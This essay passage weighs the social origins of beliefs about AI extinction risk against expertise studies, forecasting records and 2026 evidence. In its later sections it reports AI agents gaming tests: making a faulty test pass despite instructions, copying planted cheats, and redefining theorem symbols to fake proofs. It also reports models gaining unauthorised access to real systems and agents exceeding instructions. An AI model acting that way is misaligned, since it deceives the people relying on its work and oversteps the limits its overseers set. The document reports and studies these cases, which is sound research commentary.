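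Camargo also reproduces a list of eleven tactics of *denialism*, including questioning scientists' personal motives. By that test alone, Barnes and Bero would be denialists. The accompanying definition is more useful. Under it, denialists create the impression of a legitimate debate "where there is consensus based on reasoned facts and theories", so the term is hard to apply where no consensus exists.

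### Two opposite comparisons with AI

In 2018 Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risks, considered whether skepticism about superintelligence (AI much smarter than people) might become the next case of *manufactured doubt*, an organised effort to make strong evidence look unsettled to prevent regulation. He took no side on whether the skeptics were right. He distinguished doubt expressed to understand the subject better from doubt expressed for some other purpose, and found only hints of the second kind. Some academics seemed to be protecting their field's reputation, and a few executives, such as Mark Zuckerberg, had an obvious reason to avoid regulation. But nobody was running advertising campaigns, and most skeptics had no apparent ties to industry.

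Baum thought that manufactured doubt about AI could be unusually effective. Outside experts study the effects of tobacco, but many of the people who know most about AI are building it. He compared this to having the agronomists who grow tobacco study whether it causes cancer. Some AI companies also run the search engines and social networks where people get their news. The basic physics of climate change is simple enough to demonstrate in a laboratory, while forecasts about AI depend on complex ideas about intelligence.

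*Big Tech Is Taking Cues From Big Tobacco's Playbook*, in the socialist magazine Jacobin, accuses technology companies of infiltrating the academic institutions that study AI, while showing little regard for the possibility that AI could end all human life.

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, makes nearly the opposite accusation against the same companies. He is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, which investigates the harm automated systems do now. He begins with the 1953 meeting and says most industries have since copied the call for more research. In March 2026, for example, experts for Meta and YouTube argued in court that there was too little evidence to blame the companies' products for addiction. But he argues that AI companies have reversed the strategy, predicting enormous future dangers so that present ones look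 small and only the makers of AI seem able to control it.

His evidence is mostly about timing. A US government document from 2016 and a European Commission document from 2021 did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. In the spring of 2023, while European politicians were negotiating a law on AI, executives signed two open letters about catastrophe. The first letter called for a pause, but none of the executives who signed it paused. When the Commission's president repeated the second letter's warning that September, she also praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had drawn up in the United States.

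We would expect this sequence if the companies had planned a distraction, but many people with nothing to sell also became alarmed after ChatGPT appeared. Kayser-Bril wonders whether the chief executives agreed on the strategy in a secret meeting, but thinks it more likely that each noticed how well the story worked. Either could be true, and he cites no internal document to show which, whereas historians of tobacco had the companies' internal documents.

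### Testing the comparisons

If Baum's fear had come true, we would expect to find a company that publicly called the danger science fiction while its own tests showed its AI resisting correction. If Kayser-Bril were right, we would expect to find executives who warn of extinction in public but laugh about it in private. Neither Kayser-Bril nor Jacobin offers such evidence.

The few private documents that have become public fit Kayser-Bril's account poorly. In a May 2015 email made public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman told Musk he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought not, and suggested it would be better for someone other than Google to do it first. This matches his public statements that year. However, Musk was already alarmed about AI and Altman wanted his support, so the email is weaker evidence of sincerity than a memo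 to colleagues would be. It also does not show what Altman or other executives believed in 2023.

A better search might turn up the kind of evidence found in tobacco companies' papers. A 1989 planning document showed that one company knew its industry's voluntary agreements didn't work, and the companies promoted such agreements to prevent effective laws. A similar note in an AI company's files about its voluntary safety rules would support part of Kayser-Bril's case, but it wouldn't show whether the company believed its own warnings.

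The larger difference is that nobody has settled how dangerous AI is. We can call the tobacco companies' doubts manufactured because we know that smoking causes cancer. Someone who says that we don't know whether AI will escape human control may just be describing the state of the evidence, even if he owns shares in an AI company. Likewise, someone who says that AI might cause extinction isn't contradicting any established result. Both comparisons are persuasive partly because readers already know that the tobacco companies were wrong.

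A fairer comparison is with 1954, when scientists had worrying evidence about smoking but no consensus. Tobacco companies were already deceiving the public, so a lack of consensus doesn't rule out dishonesty. But a smoker in 1954 had not seen the companies' files. The sensible thing for her was to give their reassurances little weight and look at the studies of smokers and lung cancer. Someone reading an AI company's warnings or reassurances today is in much the same position, except that the studies are harder to interpret.

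The phrase "more research is needed" doesn't help identify who is honest. Cigarette companies used it to delay regulation, but people who fear AI also call for more research into how to control it. Baum adds the familiar point that proof of a catastrophe might come too late, but this reason to act early would be just as good if every AI company were honest.

Researchers could at least repeat Barnes and Bero's study. They would collect reviews of whether people could lose control of AI, hide the authors' names from the assessors, and record each author's ties both to AI companies and to the donors who fund AI safety. The second kind of tie had no real equivalent in the tobacco case. The European Environment Agency points out that sponsoring and criticising research is expensive, which favours industry over public health groups. In AI, however, wealthy people now pay for research on both sides.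 If nine in ten reviews with company money were reassuring and nine in ten with safety donors' money were alarming, a reader would have good reason to disregard both sets. She would then have to rely on reviews by people with neither tie, if she could find enough, and on the experimental results.

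## Studies of expertise after symmetry, and who counts as an expert on AI risk

A reader who sets aside everyone with a financial tie still has to decide whose judgement to rely on when she can't check the evidence herself. The symmetry principle doesn't help her decide, because it applies equally to the beliefs of experts and laymen. Harry Collins had once advised sociologists to write as if nature had no influence on scientific opinion, but he and his colleague Robert Evans later tried to explain why anyone should defer to experts.

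### Three waves

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and Evans (2002) divide the history of their field into three waves, which they admit is an outrageous simplification. During the first, in the 1950s and 1960s, social scientists tried to explain why science succeeded, and most people accepted scientists' authority even outside their own subjects. The second wave began in the early 1970s and includes the strong programme. Researchers in this wave showed that experiments and theories are not enough to end a scientific dispute, and that people without scientific qualifications sometimes know things that scientists need. These findings were a good reason to let more people take part in technical decisions, but they gave no basis for deciding who should be left out. Collins and Evans call the lack of a limit on participation the *problem of extension*.

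Their third wave treats expertise as something real that people acquire through experience, with or without formal qualifications. They thought such a theory was urgent because politics moves faster than science. A government may have to decide whether people can eat British beef while scientists are still arguing about how dangerous it is.

Their main example comes from Brian Wynne, who studied sheep farmers in Cumbria, northern England, after fallout from the Chernobyl nuclear accident contaminated their hills. The farmers knew how their sheep behaved and how rainwater moved across the land, and they had kept sheep near a nuclear plant for decades. Government scientists were reluctant to take their advice. Other writers had cited the farmers as proof that the public has expertise, but Collins and Evans reply that the farmers were a small group of specialists without certificates. Suppose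 some London financiers had bought the farms just before the accident and kept the farmers on as managers. The financiers would have gained an owner's right to be consulted without learning anything about sheep. Similarly, everyone has a claim to a say in AI policy because everyone has a stake in whether AI causes human extinction, but having a stake doesn't give anyone knowledge of whether an AI would resist correction.

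Collins and Evans also think that scientists outside their own specialism are in the same position as other citizens. By this standard, a famous chemist's signature on a statement about AI should count no more than a shopkeeper's.

Sometimes their theory favours less public involvement. In 1984 the British electricity board crashed a train into a flask for carrying nuclear fuel, and television viewers saw the flask survive. Most viewers could not have known that the board had removed the wheels from the flask's wagon, which might have dug into the ground and worsened the impact. Someone who reads an alarming or reassuring conversation with an AI system without knowing how the testers set it up is in much the same position.

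### Doing the work and talking about it

*Contributory expertise* is the ability to do a field's work well enough to add to it. *Interactional expertise* is the ability to discuss the work as its practitioners do, without necessarily being able to do it. Researchers listened to AIDS activists in San Francisco, for example, only after the activists had learned the language of clinical trials.

Collins and his colleagues test interactional expertise with the *imitation game*, adapted from Turing's test for machines. A judge who belongs to a group questions two hidden people, one a real member and the other pretending to be one. Since the 1970s, Collins has studied the physicists who look for gravitational waves. In a 2006 trial, he and one of these physicists answered the same questions about the subject, and nine other researchers in the field compared their answers. Seven couldn't tell which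 was the physicist, and two chose Collins. In other experiments, colour-blind people, who have heard others talk about colour all their lives, could pass as people with normal colour vision, but people without perfect pitch, who have seldom heard anyone discuss it, could not pass as people who have it.

The game would be a better test of whether skeptics understand the case for AI risk than Field's questions about vocabulary. If a skeptic could pass as a safety researcher, believers could no longer say that he didn't know the arguments. A believer could likewise try to pass as a skeptical machine learning researcher.

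But passing shows only that someone knows how a group thinks. A good student of astrology could pass as an astrologer. Collins and Evans exclude astrology from technical decisions, but concede that they have "almost nothing to say" about how to choose which fields are relevant. They suggest only that a field's knowledge should be continuous with that of the scientists at the centre of the dispute, as the farmers' knowledge was. AI safety research meets this condition, since many safety researchers train and study the same kinds of model as other AI researchers, but meeting it doesn't make their forecasts sound.

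### A partial retreat from symmetry

In Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins*, Collins says he changed the emphasis of his work with the 2002 paper but denies that he changed his mind. *Symmetry, Forced Asymmetry, Direct Apprehension and Elective Modernism* (Collins 2014) still defends methodological relativism for studies of scientific disputes.

Collins gives the example of the Christian mass. Many people in Northern Ireland believe that the bread and wine only represent the body and blood of Christ, while many in the South believe that they become the body and blood. A sociologist explains both beliefs by upbringing, and either could still be true. To explain them asymmetrically, she would have to say that the southerners believe in the change because it happens and they can perceive it directly, and that upbringing explains only the northerners' error. Collins calls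 a case that compels such an explanation *forced asymmetry*. He allows, for the sake of argument, that it might occur when one group says grass is green and another says it is red. He thinks it almost never occurs in science, because even specialists rely on long chains of inference and on trust in other people's results.

This is a good argument against anyone who thinks their own side of the AI debate sees the truth while the other side has been conditioned. Nobody can directly perceive that an AI will escape control in 2040, or that it won't. But Collins makes the choice between seeing the truth and being conditioned too stark. A physicist who infers something from her instruments is still responding to the world, and some chains of inference are better than others.

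Collins applies symmetry to explanation but not to policy. As president of South Africa, Thabo Mbeki held back antiretroviral drugs under the influence of scientists who thought them poisonous. Collins would explain those scientists' belief in the same way as the mainstream view, but he thinks Mbeki should have followed the people then considered wisest. Collins has therefore given up the sociologists' refusal to reach a verdict, which Lynch complained about.

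Collins's reason for deferring to experts is weaker. He and Evans say that specialists should judge what is true in their specialism because "this is the kind of society we like". Someone who wants to know whether AI is dangerous needs a reason to expect specialists to be right more often than other people. Bloor could give her one, since he counts the world among the causes of belief, and people who have worked with something for years have often corrected their mistakes by seeing how it behaves. Collins would find this harder to say because he told sociologists to leave the world out of their explanations. The third wave therefore fits Bloor's version of symmetry better than Collins's own.

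### Who chooses the question

Jasanoff (2003), in *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies*, and Wynne, in the same journal, objected that Collins and Evans took for granted the question put to experts. Somebody first has to decide what the problem is, and that decision is political. Officials who ask only whether a genetically modified crop is safe to eat leave out who will own the seeds and whether anyone needs the crop. Jasanoff also thought public participation helps hold experts to account, which is valuable even when the public has no special knowledge.

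Collins and Evans agreed that framing the question is a matter for politics, but replied that technical questions remain once people have framed it. For example, some people are better able than others to say whether a crop is poisonous. Collins and Evans had already acknowledged in 2002 that specialists "may not have been given questions that correspond with public concerns".

Their reply is right but incomplete, because whoever chooses the question also influences who counts as an expert. A government will consult safety researchers if it asks how likely AI is to cause extinction, and people who study companies and states if it asks who will gain power from AI. The AI Now Institute can reasonably complain if governments ask only the first question, whatever the answer is.

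### The experimenter's regress

In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber reported that he had used large aluminium bars to detect gravitational waves, ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. Other physicists built similar detectors and found nothing. Either Weber was wrong or their detectors were bad. A good detector would find the waves if they were there and strong enough. So to know which detectors were good, the physicists had to know whether such waves were reaching the earth, and to find that out they needed a good detector. Collins named this circle the *experimenter's regress*. Until scientists agree on the result, they have no agreed test of who is competent.

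Early readers of Collins and Evans's paper pointed out a similar problem, which the two call the *expert's regress*. People can tell who the real experts were only after the dispute is over. Collins and Evans answer that governments have to choose their experts before then.

Physicists could check Weber's claims somewhat better than the regress implies. Weber had announced that signals in his detector matched signals in another laboratory's, but the laboratories had recorded the time differently, and the signals were really about four hours apart. This was a blunder whether or not gravitational waves existed. Physicists also calibrated their detectors by feeding in pulses of known energy, though Collins objected that this assumes an artificial pulse resembles a real wave. Much more sensitive detectors of a different design found gravitational waves in 2015.

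Tests of AI systems have the same problem. Skeptics can blame the set-up when a system deceives its testers, and worried researchers can say that a system behaved well only because it detected that it was being tested. To know which tests are good, both sides would need to know whether the system has dangerous aims. Researchers can calibrate these tests too, by training a system to have a secret aim and checking whether a test finds it, though an aim that arose by accident might be harder to find. Outsiders can still lower their opinion of a researcher who makes a mistake like Weber's, whichever side she is on.

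Human extinction would settle the dispute over AI risk too late to be useful. Collins and Evans distinguish disputes that specialists can eventually settle from *historical sciences*, which deal with unique trends and in which they expect no agreement in the foreseeable future. In *reflexive* historical sciences, what people do also affects the outcome. Collins and Evans put global warming in this group, which now looks too pessimistic, since scientists have agreed that people are warming the planet. AI risk belongs there too, because warnings can lead to precautions that change the outcome. But it includes smaller questions that specialists may be able to settle, such as whether a particular training method gives AI systems unintended aims.

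### No group is expert in all four claims

The four parts of the AI risk belief call for different kinds of experience.

| Claim | Questions it raises | Relevant fields |
|---|---|---|
| AI will reach very high capability | Will AI systems keep improving? Will companies have enough money, chips and electricity? | Machine learning, economics, forecasting |
| It may pursue unintended aims | What does training actually teach a system to pursue? | Machine learning, safety testing |
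| People may fail to correct it | Could it get round its operators' controls? Would a company switch off a profitable system? | Computer security, social science |
| The harm could be extinction or permanent loss of control | What could such an AI do, and could people recover? | Biology, security, social science |

**AI developers** have contributory expertise in building the systems and see their new abilities first. This helps most with the first two claims, but building AI gives a person no practice in predicting what governments will do about it.

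Safety researchers can claim contributory expertise in finding unintended behaviour and, in some cases, in designing controls. Many have also thought for longer than anyone else about how the four claims fit together. But most know economics and politics from reading and conversation, so they have at most interactional expertise in those fields.

**Critics from science studies** know how organisations behave under pressure and how promises attract money. This helps them judge whether a company would switch off a profitable system, but not what a training method does. Some of them know more about AI than their opponents assume. Collins has written about AI's limits for decades, drawing on his knowledge of how people learn skills from one another. In 2014 he wrote that the breakthrough that would let computers become social had not yet happened. Judging whether language models are that breakthrough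 would require both his kind of knowledge and a machine learning researcher's.

Forecasters have practice in turning mixed evidence into probabilities and learning from their scores. This is the closest thing to expertise in combining the four claims, but they gained it mostly on questions that could be settled within a few years.

It would be difficult to ask each group only about the claim it knows best and multiply the answers, because the third probability depends on the first two claims being true. A security specialist would have to estimate whether people could control an AI far more capable than any she has worked with, and for that she would need to understand what the developers expect it to be able to do. Collins and Evans make a similar point about the sheep case, where someone had to understand both the farmers and the scientists before anyone could combine what they knew.

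### Track records

Another approach is to ignore credentials and judge people by how often they have been right. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. Some were specialists and others were *superforecasters*, people with unusually accurate records on short-range questions. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and about 2%.

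Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side moved the other much, despite four months of discussion and rewards for sharing their best arguments. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their opinions when nobody will be able to score them soon, which could explain why either side was stubborn.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives scores for the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by 2025. On four of them, AI did better than most participants expected. The table shows the probability each group had given each result.

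| What AI achieved | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The specialists gave each of the four results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. All four probably happened because AI was improving faster than expected, so it is safer to count them as little more than one result, favouring the specialists by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. If the results were independent, we could multiply the ratios, which would favour the specialists by about 65 to 1.

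The AI specialists may also have done better because specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own field. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. Superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and climate specialists $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with predictions of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the specialists. Specialists expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, but they were closer to the truth only in AI.

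Over all the scored questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both did no better than a simple forecast that nothing would change. Participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with how likely they thought a long-run catastrophe was, so the scores don't show which group to trust about extinction. But they are a reason not to cite the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate as the verdict of the people with the best record, since the superforecasters were the less accurate group on AI progress.

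### Newer panels

In 2025 the institute began surveying a larger group every month, as *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (2025)* describes. The experts in this group include economists and policy researchers as well as computer scientists and people in industry, so it is a different kind of group from the AI specialists of 2022.

In August and September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027 and 20% by 2030, and that superforecasters and the public answered similarly. On 20 November 2026 a mathematician announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof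 of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that two organisations specialising in computer-checked mathematics endorsed the proof the next day. One such surprise does not refute a forecast of 10%, and some panelists gave low probabilities only because the prize rules require a wait of at least two years. But nobody's credentials gave them much of an advantage on this question.

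The superforecasters have since changed their forecasts more than the experts have. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, they raised their forecast of AI's impact by 0.39 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.20 for the experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Their forecast remained slightly lower than the experts', but on one measure they now expected faster progress. Their median date for an AI that succeeds 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person eight hours was 2028, while the experts' was 2030. This suggests that the superforecasters' earlier doubts were not just a fixed attitude.

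How the Forecasting Research Institute words and reports its questions also matters. It once asked panelists what percentage of the panel would eventually say that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid, and at first reported the answers as probabilities. But a panelist who expects 60% of the panel to choose "slow" may be almost certain that "slow" will be the most common choice. The institute revised its report after readers pointed out the mistake, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

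In May and June 2026, panelists for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put it at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. So a good part of the disagreement about danger may be disagreement about capability, where forecasters can most easily build a track record.

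Superforecasters were no longer consistently less worried than experts. They gave a 70% chance that AI would cause a smaller disaster by 2050, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, while experts gave 62% and the public 35%. But neither this question nor the one about catastrophe asked about extinction, and the survey would not count an AI taking permanent control as a catastrophe if it killed fewer than a tenth of the population.

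## What direct evidence about AI does to arguments from origin

In 2025, someone who wondered whether AI could do important original mathematics had to rely mostly on other people's opinions. She could ask who paid those people and how accurate their earlier forecasts had been. By late November 2026, she could look at a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that a mathematician had found with Anthropic's model Claude.

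A strong result like this makes a belief's origin matter less. Suppose Ana gave very capable AI an 80% chance, while Ben gave it 40% because he had read Heaven's history. Both then learn of a result that is 20 times as likely if AI will reach that level as if it won't. Ana should move to about 99% and Ben to about 93%, so the gap between them shrinks from 40 percentage points to 6. If the result were only 1.1 times as likely, they would move to 81% and 42%, and Heaven's history would matter almost as much as before. These figures are invented, but the four parts of the AI risk belief differ in how much strong evidence there is about each.

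### Capability

Belsunces Gonçalves wrote in 2025 that AGI had attracted huge investment "despite lacking clear definition or technical feasibility". He also thought its promises were nearly impossible to verify at present. Two of the five works he cited on feasibility date from 2019 and 2020, before ChatGPT. Heaven called AGI a fever dream and argued that nobody knew how to build it.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is one result of 2026 that bears on these statements. Other results concern research and skilled professional work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tests how well they do the work of AI researchers and engineers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that publicly available models were getting better at this work so fast that measuring them was becoming harder. METR's *Review of the "Risks from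 automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 2026 had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. During tests, AI systems have also broken into real computer systems, something security professionals are paid to do with permission.

After these results, the flat claim that very capable AI is infeasible is out of date. So is the claim that nobody can check promises about it yet, at least for promises specific enough to name a task. In the March 2025 survey, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. The results weaken that view but don't refute it, because companies may have improved their methods as well as adding computing power.

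The complaint that "AGI" is vague is still valid. Two people could agree about every result of 2026 and disagree about whether AGI exists, because one means a system that outdoes most people on most written problems and the other means one that could replace any office worker. This vagueness now helps skeptics too, because someone determined to deny that AGI has arrived can keep raising the standard, much as Heaven complained that believers postpone their dates. He is also still right that intelligence is not a single quantity, since a system can be brilliant at proofs and poor at something else.

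His history of the people who promoted AGI is as accurate as it was in 2025, but it now matters much less to an argument about what AI can do.

### Unintended aims

The second claim is that a very capable AI may pursue aims its makers did not intend. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested a modest version of this claim in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

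In the first experiment, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then let agents see a record of their teammates' work, in which an automatic check had labelled each submission as accepted or rejected. In some experiments he planted an example of cheating in the record.

| Situation | Cheated | Comparison | Cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A teammate's accepted cheat in the record | 94% | Only honest work in the record | 4% |
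| New problem, after seeing an accepted cheat earlier | 70% | New problem, after an empty record earlier | 32% |
| A cheating neighbour in a network of 256 agents | 44% | No cheating neighbour | 2% |

Critics of earlier studies of AI misbehaviour feared that worried researchers read too much into what the systems did. Vaid left less room for this by fixing his analysis and writing down his predictions before each experiment, and by using judges who did not know which condition each submission came from. The judges were language models, though they worked from a precise definition of cheating.

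The agents' makers wanted correct code, but the agents pursued a passing result. This is a small version of the King Midas problem, but it isn't evidence of a lasting aim. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference on the new problem nearly disappeared (39% versus 32%). In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents given a second problem cheated on it.

The behaviour is not inevitable either, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that another team found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so how the models rank may depend on the task. About 80% of his agents used a single OpenAI model, all the tasks were programming problems, and he planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

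Cheating can also start without being planted. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents trying to prove theorems. One found a way to change what a theorem's symbols meant, which made an unproved conjecture trivially true. Accepted proofs went into a shared library, where other agents learned the trick, and the group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

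Companies have reported more serious lapses. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses incidents in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic blamed its own security practices and the models' "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task".

This evidence counters Andreessen's argument that AI is safe because it has no motive to kill, though none of it shows an AI that wants to harm people. A system can break a rule to finish a task without any such motive, and how much damage it does depends on the task and on what else the system can do.

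### Correction

Vaid's experiments also give some evidence about the third claim, that people may fail to correct such an AI. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. When the record did not label the cheat as accepted, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. In another experiment, where the cheat had already been accepted, 82% cheated despite a warning. However, these corrections were all messages, and nobody tried to switch an agent off or retrain it.

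The evidence about the companies' most capable systems is mostly in reports. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models to low, from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion of that rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

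A finding that today's models are too weak to cause a catastrophe supports skeptics less than it seems to. It is hardly evidence against the third claim, which is about a very capable AI, and it becomes outdated as models improve. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

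OpenAI's experience is evidence on both sides. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in September after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions. It also delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at completing tasks but did not meet the company's standard for avoiding unauthorised behaviour. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* notes that the training pause was the company's second in three months. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

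The models did something nobody had authorised, and people noticed and stopped the training. The company also accepted a delay to a product, which is some evidence against the view that competition makes stopping impossible. But a pause is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a technology, and the episode doesn't show whether people could stop a system that was better at hiding what it was doing.

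### Extinction

No result or incident of 2026 settles the fourth claim, that the harm could be human extinction or a permanent loss of control. The nearest evidence concerns safeguards. The Next Web reports, for example, that Anthropic ran 133 million chats with contractors without the filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. That is a reason to doubt the company's care, but it isn't evidence of how many people such a weapon would kill or whether the survivors could recover.

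People still have to rely on argument and testimony to judge whether AI that improves itself will suddenly become able to overpower humanity. Ajeya Cotra, who works with METR, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026) that there is "vast and hard-to-reduce uncertainty" about this. A reader can examine her reasons, but no test result will show how much weight to give them. The forecasters' records help little, because accuracy on short-range questions was almost unrelated to how likely people thought a catastrophe was.

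The origins of the belief therefore still matter here, and a reader may have to treat two statements by the same speaker differently. Suppose an AI company employee says that models are improving quickly and that they might kill everyone. The reader can check the first statement against published results and largely ignore the employee's shares and friends. For the second, she should ask what he knows about it, whom he learned it from and what he gains by saying it. She should ask the same of an investor who says that extinction is absurd.

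Believers were right about capability, which earns them some trust about extinction, since they saw something important that others missed. But Andreessen also expected AI to become extremely powerful, and he thinks the danger of extinction is very low. Being right about capability can't support both his view of extinction and Yudkowsky's, because the two conflict.

### Can such futures be disproved?

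Bareis and colleagues wrote that the futures in the papers they reviewed "can neither be proven or disproven", and that people can only judge how plausible they are. This fits extinction fairly well, because nobody would be left to confirm it and no number of safe years would refute the claim that it *may* happen.

It fits the first claim poorly. "AI will be very capable" is too vague to test, but "AI will help to prove a famous conjecture by 2027" could have turned out false. It partly fits the second and third claims. Researchers can test whether present systems break rules and ignore corrections, but they then have to argue about how far the results apply to stronger systems.

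Bareis and colleagues could answer that they meant the whole story, in which an AI becomes very capable, escapes control and destroys humanity. Nobody can confirm that story while one part remains unconfirmed, but evidence against any necessary part is evidence against the whole. If AI had stopped improving in 2025, or if every attempt to produce unintended behaviour had failed, this path to extinction would now look much less likely. Bareis and colleagues searched the literature in September 2024, so they could not have found the experiments and incidents of 2026.

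### Evidence from interested parties

A critic can object that direct evidence has social origins too, since AI companies and people close to them produce much of it. Gyges (2026) makes this argument about METR in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would normally have a conflict of interest. He adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

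These are good reasons to trust METR's judgment less, but how much less should depend on what METR concludes. If friendship makes its staff lenient, their agreement that the risk is low deserves less weight and their criticism of Anthropic's report deserves more. Someone who thinks METR's social circle is prone to alarm should do the opposite. Neither suspicion matters much if outsiders can reproduce the result.

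| Evidence | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Nearly everything: the definitions, the statement and each step |
| Kinniment and colleagues' tests of public models | Much of it, by testing the same models |
| Vaid's experiments | Much of it, by repeating the design; he has promised to release the data and code |
| OpenAI's pause | That the company announced it and delayed a product, but little about what happened inside |
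| Anthropic's risk rating | The published reasoning, but not the confidential evidence |

Even in mathematics, the DeepMind agents' trick shows why an outsider has to check the definitions as well as the steps.

Outsiders can see more inside companies in some investigations than in others. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and METR found few redactions that mattered to its conclusions. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review but removed nothing from it. However, Jurkovic and colleagues had worked only from the company's internal report. Examples missing from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. The redactions were heavier in November. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*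 (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster.

That may be a sincere reason, and people worried about a race might even approve of it. But readers still have to rely on METR's judgement, which is why Gyges's objection has force. Cotra thinks that companies' safety claims are currently too imprecise to verify, and that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Readers would still have to trust that the investigators weren't lying, but they could decide for themselves what the evidence meant. She admits that METR did not fully do this when it investigated an incident at OpenAI, because it published a description of its methods but not its prompts or code.
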